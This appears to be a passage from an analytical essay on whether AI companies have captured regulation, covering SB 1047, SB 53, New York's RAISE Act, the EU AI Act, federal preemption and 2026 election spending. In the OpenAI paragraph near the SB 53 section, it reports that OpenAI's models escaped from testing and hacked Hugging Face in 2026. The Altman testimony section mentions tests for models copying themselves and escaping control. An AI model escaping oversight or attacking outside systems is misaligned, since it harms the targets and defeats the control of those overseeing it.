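Other companies opposed SB 1047 outright. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day as Anthropic's second letter, arguing that only the federal government should regulate frontier models and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said the bill would hinder innovation and investment. The legislature passed it anyway, by 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

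In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought it should have taken into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. Newsom faced pressure from politicians as well as companies. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) had written that the bill still had "substantial problems" after the August amendments, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, opposed it too. Some of these politicians represented districts with many technology companies, so their opposition was not entirely independent of the industry's, but it does not show that the industry caused the veto.

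### SB 53, the law that replaced it

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their recommendations. Newsom signed it that September. The table compares SB 1047 as it passed with Anthropic's requests of July 2024 and with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | Anthropic's requests, July 2024 | SB 53 as signed, 2025 |
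|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety plan, with contents up to the company | Publish and follow a safety plan, with contents largely up to the company |
| Liability for a disaster | Damages, plus penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 per cent for repeat violations | Shared liability if a poor plan contributed | No new liability |
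| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No request | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No | No |

In 2025, SB 53 gave Anthropic the reporting deadline and whistleblower rule it had wanted a year earlier, and roughly the main duty too. Anthropic supported the bill and praised it for relying on disclosure instead of what the company called the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." But the law omits liability for disasters, the part of Anthropic's 2024 proposal that would have cost developers most. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* points out that published safety plans may still help courts decide what counts as reasonable care. The law does not direct courts to use the plans that way.

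The maximum penalties also differ greatly. If a developer had spent $1 billion on computing to train a model, SB 1047 would have allowed up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, and only for failures such as not publishing a plan, not following it, or not reporting an incident.

OpenAI got much less than Anthropic. Its August 2025 request to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked him to treat any developer as complying with state law if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 lets California's emergency services office accept compliance with a federal standard in place of the state's incident-reporting rules, but only if that standard is at least as strict. Neither the EU code nor a signed agreement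 to have models tested counts.

Lawmakers weakened California's AI safety bill in the last weeks before it passed. In July a committee had added a requirement for yearly outside audits from 2030 despite the industry's objections, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). By September, lawmakers had removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, ended whistleblower protection for contractors, and dropped the requirement that developers publish risk assessments of models they used internally. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) was unusually direct about the reason, listing these among the ways in which lawmakers had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

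One cut is particularly hard to defend. The July draft required companies to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if the theft could lead to safety risks. The final law requires a report only if somebody is injured or killed. In San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, explains that a thief with full control of a model can train away its safeguards. The state would want to know about such a theft before anyone was hurt. Confidentiality is a poor reason for the change, because the law already exempts incident reports from public records requests.

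It is less clear who asked for each cut. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. He said Anthropic had given technical help and Wiener had talked to TechNet, a trade association for large technology companies. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce officially opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. When the newspaper asked who had wanted which edits, Wiener's staff replied that they were "unable to answer these questions".

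The governor had influence of his own, since he had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, and could veto SB 53 too. Still, SB 53 makes his reasons for the earlier veto look incomplete. He complained in 2024 that SB 1047 covered only the biggest models, yet he signed SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The San Francisco Public Press counted five such developers, all based in the Bay Area: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

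An earlier draft set that threshold at $100 million. Raising it spared smaller developers, which is the opposite of what would happen if large companies had used the bill to keep out competitors. Another of the September amendments strengthened the bill by lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries that defines a catastrophic risk from 100 to 50.

The experts' report is a useful measure of the public interest because Newsom commissioned it before the final bargaining began. It recommended outside assessments of developers, but the final law left them out. The evidence therefore fits corrosive capture fairly well. Moss and Carpenter would call this capture weak, since Californians are presumably better off with SB 53 than with no law.

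OpenAI has since changed its position. In August 2026, after its models had escaped from testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, it asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The following month it endorsed SB 813, a bill on independent risk assessments (Nair, 2026). These assessments are close to the audits that the industry had helped to remove a year earlier.

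### How California's compromise reached New York

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Alex Bores, its author in the Assembly, later ran for Congress, and a super PAC funded by the AI industry campaigned against him. The act covered models above the same limits as SB 1047. It banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Developers had 72 hours to report any incident, including the theft of a model, that showed an increased risk of serious harm.

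Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised the bill that month as too broad and warned that its fines could endanger smaller companies. Trade associations urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or amend it. She signed it on 19 December only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite much of it, and she signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the final law as largely California's text with several New York provisions added.

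The main duties now apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law no longer includes the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and it also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections that appeared in earlier drafts.

Even so, New York's law is stronger than California's in some respects. It kept the 72-hour deadline, and it gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules. Large developers will pay for the office through fees. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) adds that developers will have to disclose who owns them. The office has more authority than California's regulator, which would be odd if companies had written the final terms.

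Hochul said the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Using the same terms in two large states also makes a law cheaper to obey, without necessarily making it less useful. President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws eight days before Hochul signed the act, so she also had reason to avoid a law much stricter than California's. Andrews says in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, though she also describes the sponsors pushing for stronger rules.

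Industry pressure in California probably also influenced New York's law. SB 53 was already a compromise, so when Hochul modeled New York's law on it, companies did not have to win each concession again. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and how strong it is in practice will depend heavily on the rules the new office writes.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models such as the one later used in ChatGPT. It concentrated on high-risk uses of AI, including recruitment and credit scoring. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways, according to documents that *Time* magazine obtained. The final act matched OpenAI's position on this point.

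Companies were less successful at exempting the models from binding rules altogether. The European Parliament voted for separate duties for these models in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT appeared. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed letting developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had lobbied against strict rules. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister who held shares in the company.

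The three governments mostly lost. Under the December 2023 agreement, all providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also document how their models work. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The threshold is a tenth of the one in California and New York, so the European law covers more models.

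Lobbying may have lightened these duties. But the final act regulated general-purpose models much more heavily than the first draft did, which is hard to reconcile with capture. ChatGPT had made the technology famous while the law was still being negotiated, so the outcome looks more like Wilson's entrepreneurial politics.

The act left the practical details to a code of practice. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the code between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that developers had attended special workshops with the experts, while other participants had fewer chances to be heard. In the third of four versions, the experts moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that developers of high-risk models had to assess to a list of risks to consider. This suited companies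 that wanted a shorter code, but some safety researchers also wanted the code to focus on catastrophes.

The final code still requires developers of models with systemic risk to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the code, accepting outside scrutiny in Europe in the same summer that California lawmakers dropped it from SB 53. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code went far beyond the act. Meta must still comply with the law and has to show in some other way that it does.

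The duties on new general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, several hundred times California's maximum fine for one violation.

Companies had more success delaying the rules for high-risk uses. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause important parts of the act for two years. A spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package of changes called the "digital omnibus". In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules for uses such as recruitment from August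 2026 to December 2027. They also agreed to postpone the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, from August 2027 to August 2028.

The companies therefore got a delay of 16 months for the first group and 12 for the second, but no pause in the duties on general-purpose models. Delay is a typical form of corrosive capture, but this one had a practical reason. The bodies writing the technical standards for compliance were badly behind schedule, and some countries had not yet appointed regulators. The Commission was also worried about Europe's weak economic growth and under pressure from the Trump administration to relax its technology rules. Lobbying may have made the delay longer or more likely, but the late standards would have been a problem even without it.

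### The attempt to override state laws

Federal preemption would have helped companies more than any of these amendments, because it could have overridden the state laws altogether. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to exempt developers from state AI rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In May the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft urged the Senate to keep the clause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it.

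On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, since even Ted Cruz, the clause's main sponsor in the Senate, voted for removal once he knew he had lost, but it was still a heavy defeat. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected because states did not want to lose their powers, and campaigners for children's safety had objected too. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. The music industry is important in her state, which has a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. The AI companies faced opposition from other organised interests as well as from the diffuse public.

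Supporters tried again that autumn, but failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump instead signed an executive order in which he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered burdensome, and called for a national law to override state AI laws. He asked Congress to leave states' child safety laws alone. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself.

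The order was close to what several companies wanted, but Trump had his own reasons for issuing it. He generally opposed regulation, and many of his advisers thought regulation would help China overtake the United States. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then his AI adviser, had also argued for preemption. Companies may not need to lobby an official much if he comes from their industry and already agrees with them.

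The White House sent Congress its recommendations for a national law in March 2026, but Congress has not overridden the states' frontier AI laws since then. California was still working out how to implement SB 53 in November, when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examined the state's choices. Some large companies have become less eager for Congress to override state laws, at least in public. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accusing companies of lamenting a reckless AI race "while fighting commonsense guardrails".

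### Washington's powers and promises in 2026

The Trump administration took a good deal of control over frontier models while trying to stop states from regulating AI. An executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary framework for the government to examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and specified that this was not a licensing system. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, argued that the result was a licensing system in practice.

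The government took Anthropic's best products off the market for 19 days, so it does not appear to have been captured by the company. Any influence Anthropic had over the Commerce Department that month was not enough to prevent this. The episode is evidence against the idea that AI companies always get the weak oversight they are supposed to want.

Stigler thought industries hoped to use the state's power to exclude competitors, as established airlines did through the Civil Aeronautics Board. An official who can delay one developer's model can likewise help its rivals. If models routinely need approval before release, companies with large Washington offices will also get it more easily than newcomers. There is no good evidence that a competitor prompted the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI, its closest rival, faced limits too. The government's power to halt a release is therefore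 evidence of its strength, but it doesn't show whose interests the government will serve.

The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, which makes the companies' influence on it harder to judge. Anyone can compare the drafts of a published bill with the companies' letters, but when officials and companies settle the terms of access in private, outsiders cannot tell whether the officials made a sensible accommodation or did the companies a favour.

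On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

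Unlike a law, the accord needed the companies' signatures, so they could refuse any term they strongly disliked, no matter who drafted it. But the government had already forced one signatory to withdraw its models that summer, so refusing may have seemed risky. The accord could be softer than a law and still commit the companies to more than they would have offered unprompted.

The companies are to hire the auditors, which normally means choosing and paying them. An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, and this has long been a problem in accounting. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies, though the companies still pay those firms. SB 1047 would also have had developers hire their own auditors, but the state would have regulated the audits, the attorney general could have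 read the full reports, and an auditor that knowingly misrepresented its findings would have broken the law. The accord also sets the deadline for hiring auditors a month before the deadline for minimum standards, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has settled what counts as good internal controls.

### How strong is the case for capture?

The table shows how well each case meets Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. Their definition also requires a consistent pattern, which no single case could establish.

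| Case | Did the public lose? | What did companies do? | Did they cause the result? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 amendments, August 2024 | Unclear, since the changes may have made the bill more workable | Anthropic requested specific changes | Very probably, in part | Influence shown, capture not shown |
| SB 1047 veto, September 2024 | Possibly | OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and others opposed the bill | Unclear, since Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument and members of Congress also objected | Not shown |
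| Late cuts to SB 53, 2025 | Probably, on audits and stolen models | Trade associations demanded amendments | Probably, since a committee attributed the cuts to opposition concerns | Strongest case, for weak corrosive capture |
| RAISE Act amendments | Partly, though New York gained a stronger regulator than California's | Companies and trade associations pressed for changes | Plausibly, but Hochul also wanted to match California | Plausible |
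| EU duties on general-purpose models | No, if the duties are worth their cost | OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha lobbied for lighter rules | They may have softened the duties but did not prevent them | Companies mostly lost |
| EU delay for high-risk uses | Probably, for as long as the delay lasts | More than 40 European companies asked for a pause | Partly at most, since the standards were late | Plausible |
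| Bar on state AI laws, July 2025 | No, because the Senate removed it | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied for it | They failed | Companies lost |
| Executive order against state laws, December 2025 | Little so far, since the main state laws survive | Several companies had sought preemption | Unclear, since Trump and his advisers already favoured it | Not shown |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Unclear | No evidence that a rival asked for it | No evidence | Anthropic lost |
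| White House accord, September 2026 | Too early to judge | Companies agreed to the terms | They could have refused, but under pressure | Too early to judge |

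## Do large AI companies want strict rules or weak ones?

In most of these cases, companies that got what they wanted weakened or delayed a rule. AI companies, however, are often accused of wanting too much regulation. Investors, a White House adviser and open-weight developers, who publish their models for anyone to run, have accused leading firms of spreading fear so that governments will shut out start-ups and open-weight developers, which would be entry-barrier capture. Other critics say the same firms praise regulation in general but fight the bills that would bind them. That would be corrosive capture. Both accusations could be true, of different companies or of one company at different times.

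### Altman's request for a licence

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate subcommittee. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. A model would have to pass safety tests before release, for example on whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and independent experts would audit the results. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

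Altman told another senator that licences were "not for what these models are capable of today" but for far more powerful systems. GeekWire reported that he also wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own. Under that plan, a small start-up would not need a licence until it became a serious competitor, by which time OpenAI would presumably have one.

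Open-weight developers had more to fear from licensing. An agency can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's computers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. An agency that wanted to be able to revoke its licences might therefore refuse to license open releases at all. The difficulty of recalling a model is also the best public-interest argument for licensing. Regulators should check before release whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, especially if the release cannot be undone.

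Large companies disagreed about this. IBM's representative at the hearing, Christina Montgomery, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. A month later, Google told the Commerce Department that it preferred to have existing regulators oversee AI, with advice from a central technical agency, rather than a "Department of AI".

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, said on a podcast that July that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel", with so many lawyers and compliance checklists that nobody else could afford to compete. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*, reported that his firm would not say which companies he meant. Andreessen thought they wanted protection from open-source models as well as from start-ups. He had already argued, in an essay quoted in The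 Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, that governments should not let big companies capture regulation through "incorrect claims of AI risk".

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture. Hassabis said he disagreed. The accusers had interests of their own that licensing could have hurt. Meta was giving away its Llama models, Andreessen sat on Meta's board, and his firm invests in start-ups.

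### Bootleggers and Baptists

Andreessen took his argument from the economist Bruce Yandle, who set it out in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983, while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. Yandle's example was laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for them on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them too, because their legal competitors had to close. Officials were content because the laws were easy to administer.

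Yandle began reviewing proposed regulations for the federal government in 1976. He expected companies to welcome his attempts to get rid of costly rules, but some were afraid he would succeed. He concluded that industries do best when there is a real public concern to address and the "solution" also brings them money. Stigler had explained why an industry might want regulation, and Yandle added a reason why the public might accept it. Industry and public supporters can back the same regulation without conspiring or even meeting.

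The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the model to AI. It casts safety campaigners as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers, though it accepts that many of the campaigners are sincere. Regulation raises everyone's costs, but it hurts smaller companies more because large ones can spread a fixed cost over more sales. R Street thinks large developers have a strong motive to support regulation because competition is fierce. The technical lead has passed between five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80 per cent since 2023.

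This establishes a motive but doesn't show that any company acted on it. R Street says the result is the same whether or not the industry lobbied for it, but Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture is stricter and requires intent. R Street proposes private governance by insurers, standard-setting bodies and other firms that compete to certify models as safe. One of its examples, credit-rating agencies, is unfortunate because the companies that sell bonds pay for the ratings, and agencies gave top ratings to many of the mortgage securities that failed in 2007 and 2008.

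The analogy has another weakness. Bootleggers were already breaking the law, so Sunday closing laws cost them nothing. An AI developer has to obey the safety rule it supports, and it gains a competitive advantage only if the rule costs its rivals more.

Yandle's model also applies to deregulation. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review that uses the theory this way, found that which moral arguments win varies greatly from one administration to another. People who want fewer AI rules can appeal to free speech, small business or competition with China, and some of them will also make money if they succeed. Andreessen may sincerely believe in open competition, but it is also good for his investments. Nearly every policy has both sincere supporters and people who profit from it, so finding a bootlegger on one side of the AI debate proves very little.

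Some scholars still think the risk of entry barriers calls for caution. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture because the subject is technical, the stakes are high and a few companies hold most of the power. Metcalf warns that captured rules could entrench those companies and treat smaller developers unjustly, and criticises several proposals for preventing this. The paper defines capture as powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. This definition fits licensing well, but it less easily covers a company that gets a rule abolished.

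The law professor Gregory Dickinson goes further in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), arguing that laws written for a particular technology tend to favour established firms and go out of date, and that courts can handle most harms from AI with the general law on fraud, contracts and injury. General law is harder for one industry to capture. But it mostly works after somebody has been hurt, which is too late if the harm is a catastrophe, and the developer may not be able to pay for the damage.

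### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay comparing AI to "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", 404 Media reported. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

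Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei answered at more length a week later. He pointed out that California's SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its main duties, and added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. Reid Hoffman, an investor and Microsoft director, also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

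Sacks was right that Anthropic had lobbied for state regulation and helped defeat the federal ban on it, but it is implausible that the company was "principally responsible" for states' efforts to regulate AI. R Street counted more than 1,500 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in a year, and few of them could have come from one company with a small lobbying staff. Anthropic also did not originate California's safety bills, and it asked for the first of them to be weakened.

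Recent events weaken the charge of "fear-mongering," which implies that the fear is unjustified. By the spring of 2026, the Trump administration was preparing its own reviews of new models, and the National Security Agency was using one to find vulnerabilities in Microsoft products, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. A company can also profit from a warning that is true. Anthropic sells to businesses that want AI they can trust, so a reputation for taking danger seriously probably helps its sales whatever Congress does.

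### Praising regulation and opposing bills

There is also evidence for the opposite accusation, that large AI companies want weak rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, points out that companies had welcomed government interest in AI safety until California proposed SB 1047, which much of the industry fought hard despite its narrow scope. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, who were more worried about missing or weak rules than about strict ones.

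Altman changed his position within two years. In 2023, he asked for an agency to license and audit the riskiest models (Fortune, 2025). In May 2025, he returned to the Senate with three other technology executives, and Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described them urging lawmakers to take a hands-off approach. Altman warned that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for America's lead.

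The timing does not fit well with a plan to keep rivals out. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap open-weight model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best. If OpenAI had wanted licences to suppress such competitors, it should have wanted them more after that, but it asked for less regulation. However, asking for a licensing agency may have seemed pointless once Trump had replaced a president more sympathetic to AI safety rules, and Altman may have changed his mind about the risks.

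By 2026 the main companies disagreed about several important measures. The table compares their positions, the public-interest case for each, and the commercial advantage each would bring.

| | Backed in 2025–26 | Opposed in 2025–26 | Public-interest case | Commercial advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The EU's code of practice; from August 2026, a stronger SB 53 | In 2025, separate state rules and approval before release | One national standard is clearer, and federal agencies know more about security | Fewer sets of rules to follow |
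| Anthropic | SB 53, the EU code and limits on chip exports to China | The ban on state AI laws | Disclosure lets outsiders check a developer's safety claims | A reputation for safety, and weaker Chinese rivals |
| Google | The EU code, with reservations; the ban on state AI laws | Broad disclosure duties, and liability for customers' misuse | Developers often cannot see how customers use a model | Protected trade secrets and less liability |
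| Meta | The ban on state AI laws | The EU code | Free models spread the benefits of AI and let outsiders study it | Fewer duties on the models it publishes |
| Andreessen Horowitz | A national law against harmful uses, with basic disclosure by developers | State rules on how developers build models | Start-ups cannot afford compliance departments | Faster growth for its investments, which include OpenAI |

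The five large AI companies differ on whether they want strict rules. Each tends to favour rules that suit what its business already does, such as publishing safety plans, keeping training data secret or giving models away.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) adapts a distinction that the legal scholar Tim Wu drew in 2003, when he studied how file-sharing software got around copyright law. A technology can help a company avoid an existing law or change what lawmakers do next.

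Federated learning is an example of avoidance. It trains a model on users' own devices and collects only the results, which protects privacy. It also means the company never holds the data in one place. In 2021 Google told the EU that such techniques would make it difficult to give officials the direct access to datasets that the draft AI Act required.

Open-source software and safety testing are examples of the other kind. Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, and the final version exempted free and open-source systems except in high-risk and certain other uses. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle, wanted similar exceptions throughout SB 1047. Developers of closed models promised to add safeguards if tests found that a model had become dangerous. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so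 that a larger fire has no fuel. Lawmakers have less reason to step in when a company already regulates itself. Anthropic and OpenAI also told lawmakers that the science of testing is too "nascent" for detailed rules.

Yew and Judge do not claim that these techniques protect no one, and their examples cannot show why companies adopted them. A privacy tool may both protect users and inconvenience regulators. Voluntary safety plans did not keep California from legislating, but SB 53 lets companies decide most of what those plans contain, which is roughly what the backburning theory would predict.

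### Who is exempt, and what do the others pay?

A rule meant to keep out small competitors has to cost them something. To test for this, one can check whether the rule exempts small firms and how large its costs are relative to the revenue of the firms it covers.

SB 53's main duties apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Suppose that compliance costs $5 million a year, which would pay for a good number of lawyers and safety staff. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $7 billion a year in October 2025, so its burden would be

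$5 million ÷ $7 billion = 0.07 per cent of revenue.

The burden would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company just above the threshold and 25 per cent for a start-up with $20 million in revenue. A burden that large could ruin the start-up, but the law exempts it from the main duties. It would still have to publish some basic information and report serious incidents if it trained a model above the computing limit.

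SB 53 is therefore a poor tool for excluding start-ups, and Sacks's charge fails this test. The exemption creates a problem for a company about to reach $500 million, but a developer that size can probably afford a few million dollars. In July 2025 Anthropic suggested a national law with a lower threshold of around $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on research and equipment. That would have covered some of its younger rivals, but not a typical start-up.

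The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI look more like a barrier. They have no revenue threshold, although the AI Act allows the smallest firms some simpler paperwork and caps small companies' fines at a lower level. The act requires firms that sell high-risk AI to have a quality management system. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, the Centre for European Policy Studies and two consultancies estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

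| Annual revenue | Set-up cost as a share of one year's revenue | Yearly maintenance as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| €2 million | 9.7–16.5% | 3.6% |
| €10 billion | 0.002–0.003% | 0.0007% |

The smaller company's burden is 5,000 times as large in proportion. In practice the gap would be narrower, because a big company would have more products to document and many firms already have such a system. But small companies would still bear the heavier burden, so large companies that wanted to hold them back should have been keen for these rules to take effect. Instead, Airbus, ASML and dozens of other European companies asked for a delay. Many of them mainly use AI rather than sell it, so they had little reason to think about excluding AI start-ups. Still, their request is what one would expect from companies that wanted to lower their own costs.

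### Would the company bind itself?

Endorsing a principle commits a company to little, as ExxonMobil's endorsement of a carbon tax showed. A better test is whether the company supports the text of a bill that could pass. OpenAI did badly on this test in 2024 and 2025. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, although the bill resembled what Altman had asked for in 2023, including outside audits. Its argument for leaving regulation to the federal government was reasonable, but in 2025 Altman also opposed requiring federal approval before models are released.

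OpenAI's later support for stronger rules in California, including a specific bill, looks different, but it came after OpenAI's models had hacked another company, when stricter rules may have seemed likely anyway. A company might then reasonably choose to help write the rules rather than fight them, as some utilities did with climate legislation.

Anthropic has a better record, since it endorsed SB 53 before the bill became law. But the law mostly required Anthropic to keep doing what it was already doing. It had published a safety plan of the required kind in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own. Anthropic's 2024 proposal that developers should share liability for disasters caused by poor safety plans is better evidence of sincerity, because a successful lawsuit could have cost it far more than writing a plan.

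The last test is whether a company accepts duties that weigh more heavily on itself than on its rivals. Companies rarely volunteer for such duties, and some of the rules they request would burden their rivals more. Anthropic has campaigned for tighter limits on exports of advanced chips to China, which would make it harder for Chinese developers to train competing models, including many of the best open-weight ones. The accusation of shutting out rivals fits this campaign much better than it fits SB 53. Anthropic argues that the chips would strengthen an authoritarian government's military and surveillance, and many security officials with no commercial stake agree. Over the same concern, it stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025, giving up revenue that one of its executives put in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Nvidia, which makes the chips, opposes tight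 limits and also makes a public-interest argument, that Chinese companies will develop their own chips if they cannot buy American ones.

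## What happened when AI money met voters in 2026?

The companies took their disagreements over regulation into the 2026 congressional elections. Two networks of super PACs spent AI money on candidates, one to get lighter rules and the other to get stricter ones. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November and that most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost. That day, voters in dozens of towns and counties also turned against data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models.

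### Two networks and several smaller groups

Leading the Future, a super PAC started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. It passes most of what it spends to two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. These four people and the firm Andreessen Horowitz gave the network a total of $125 million, according to election filings cited in Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026).

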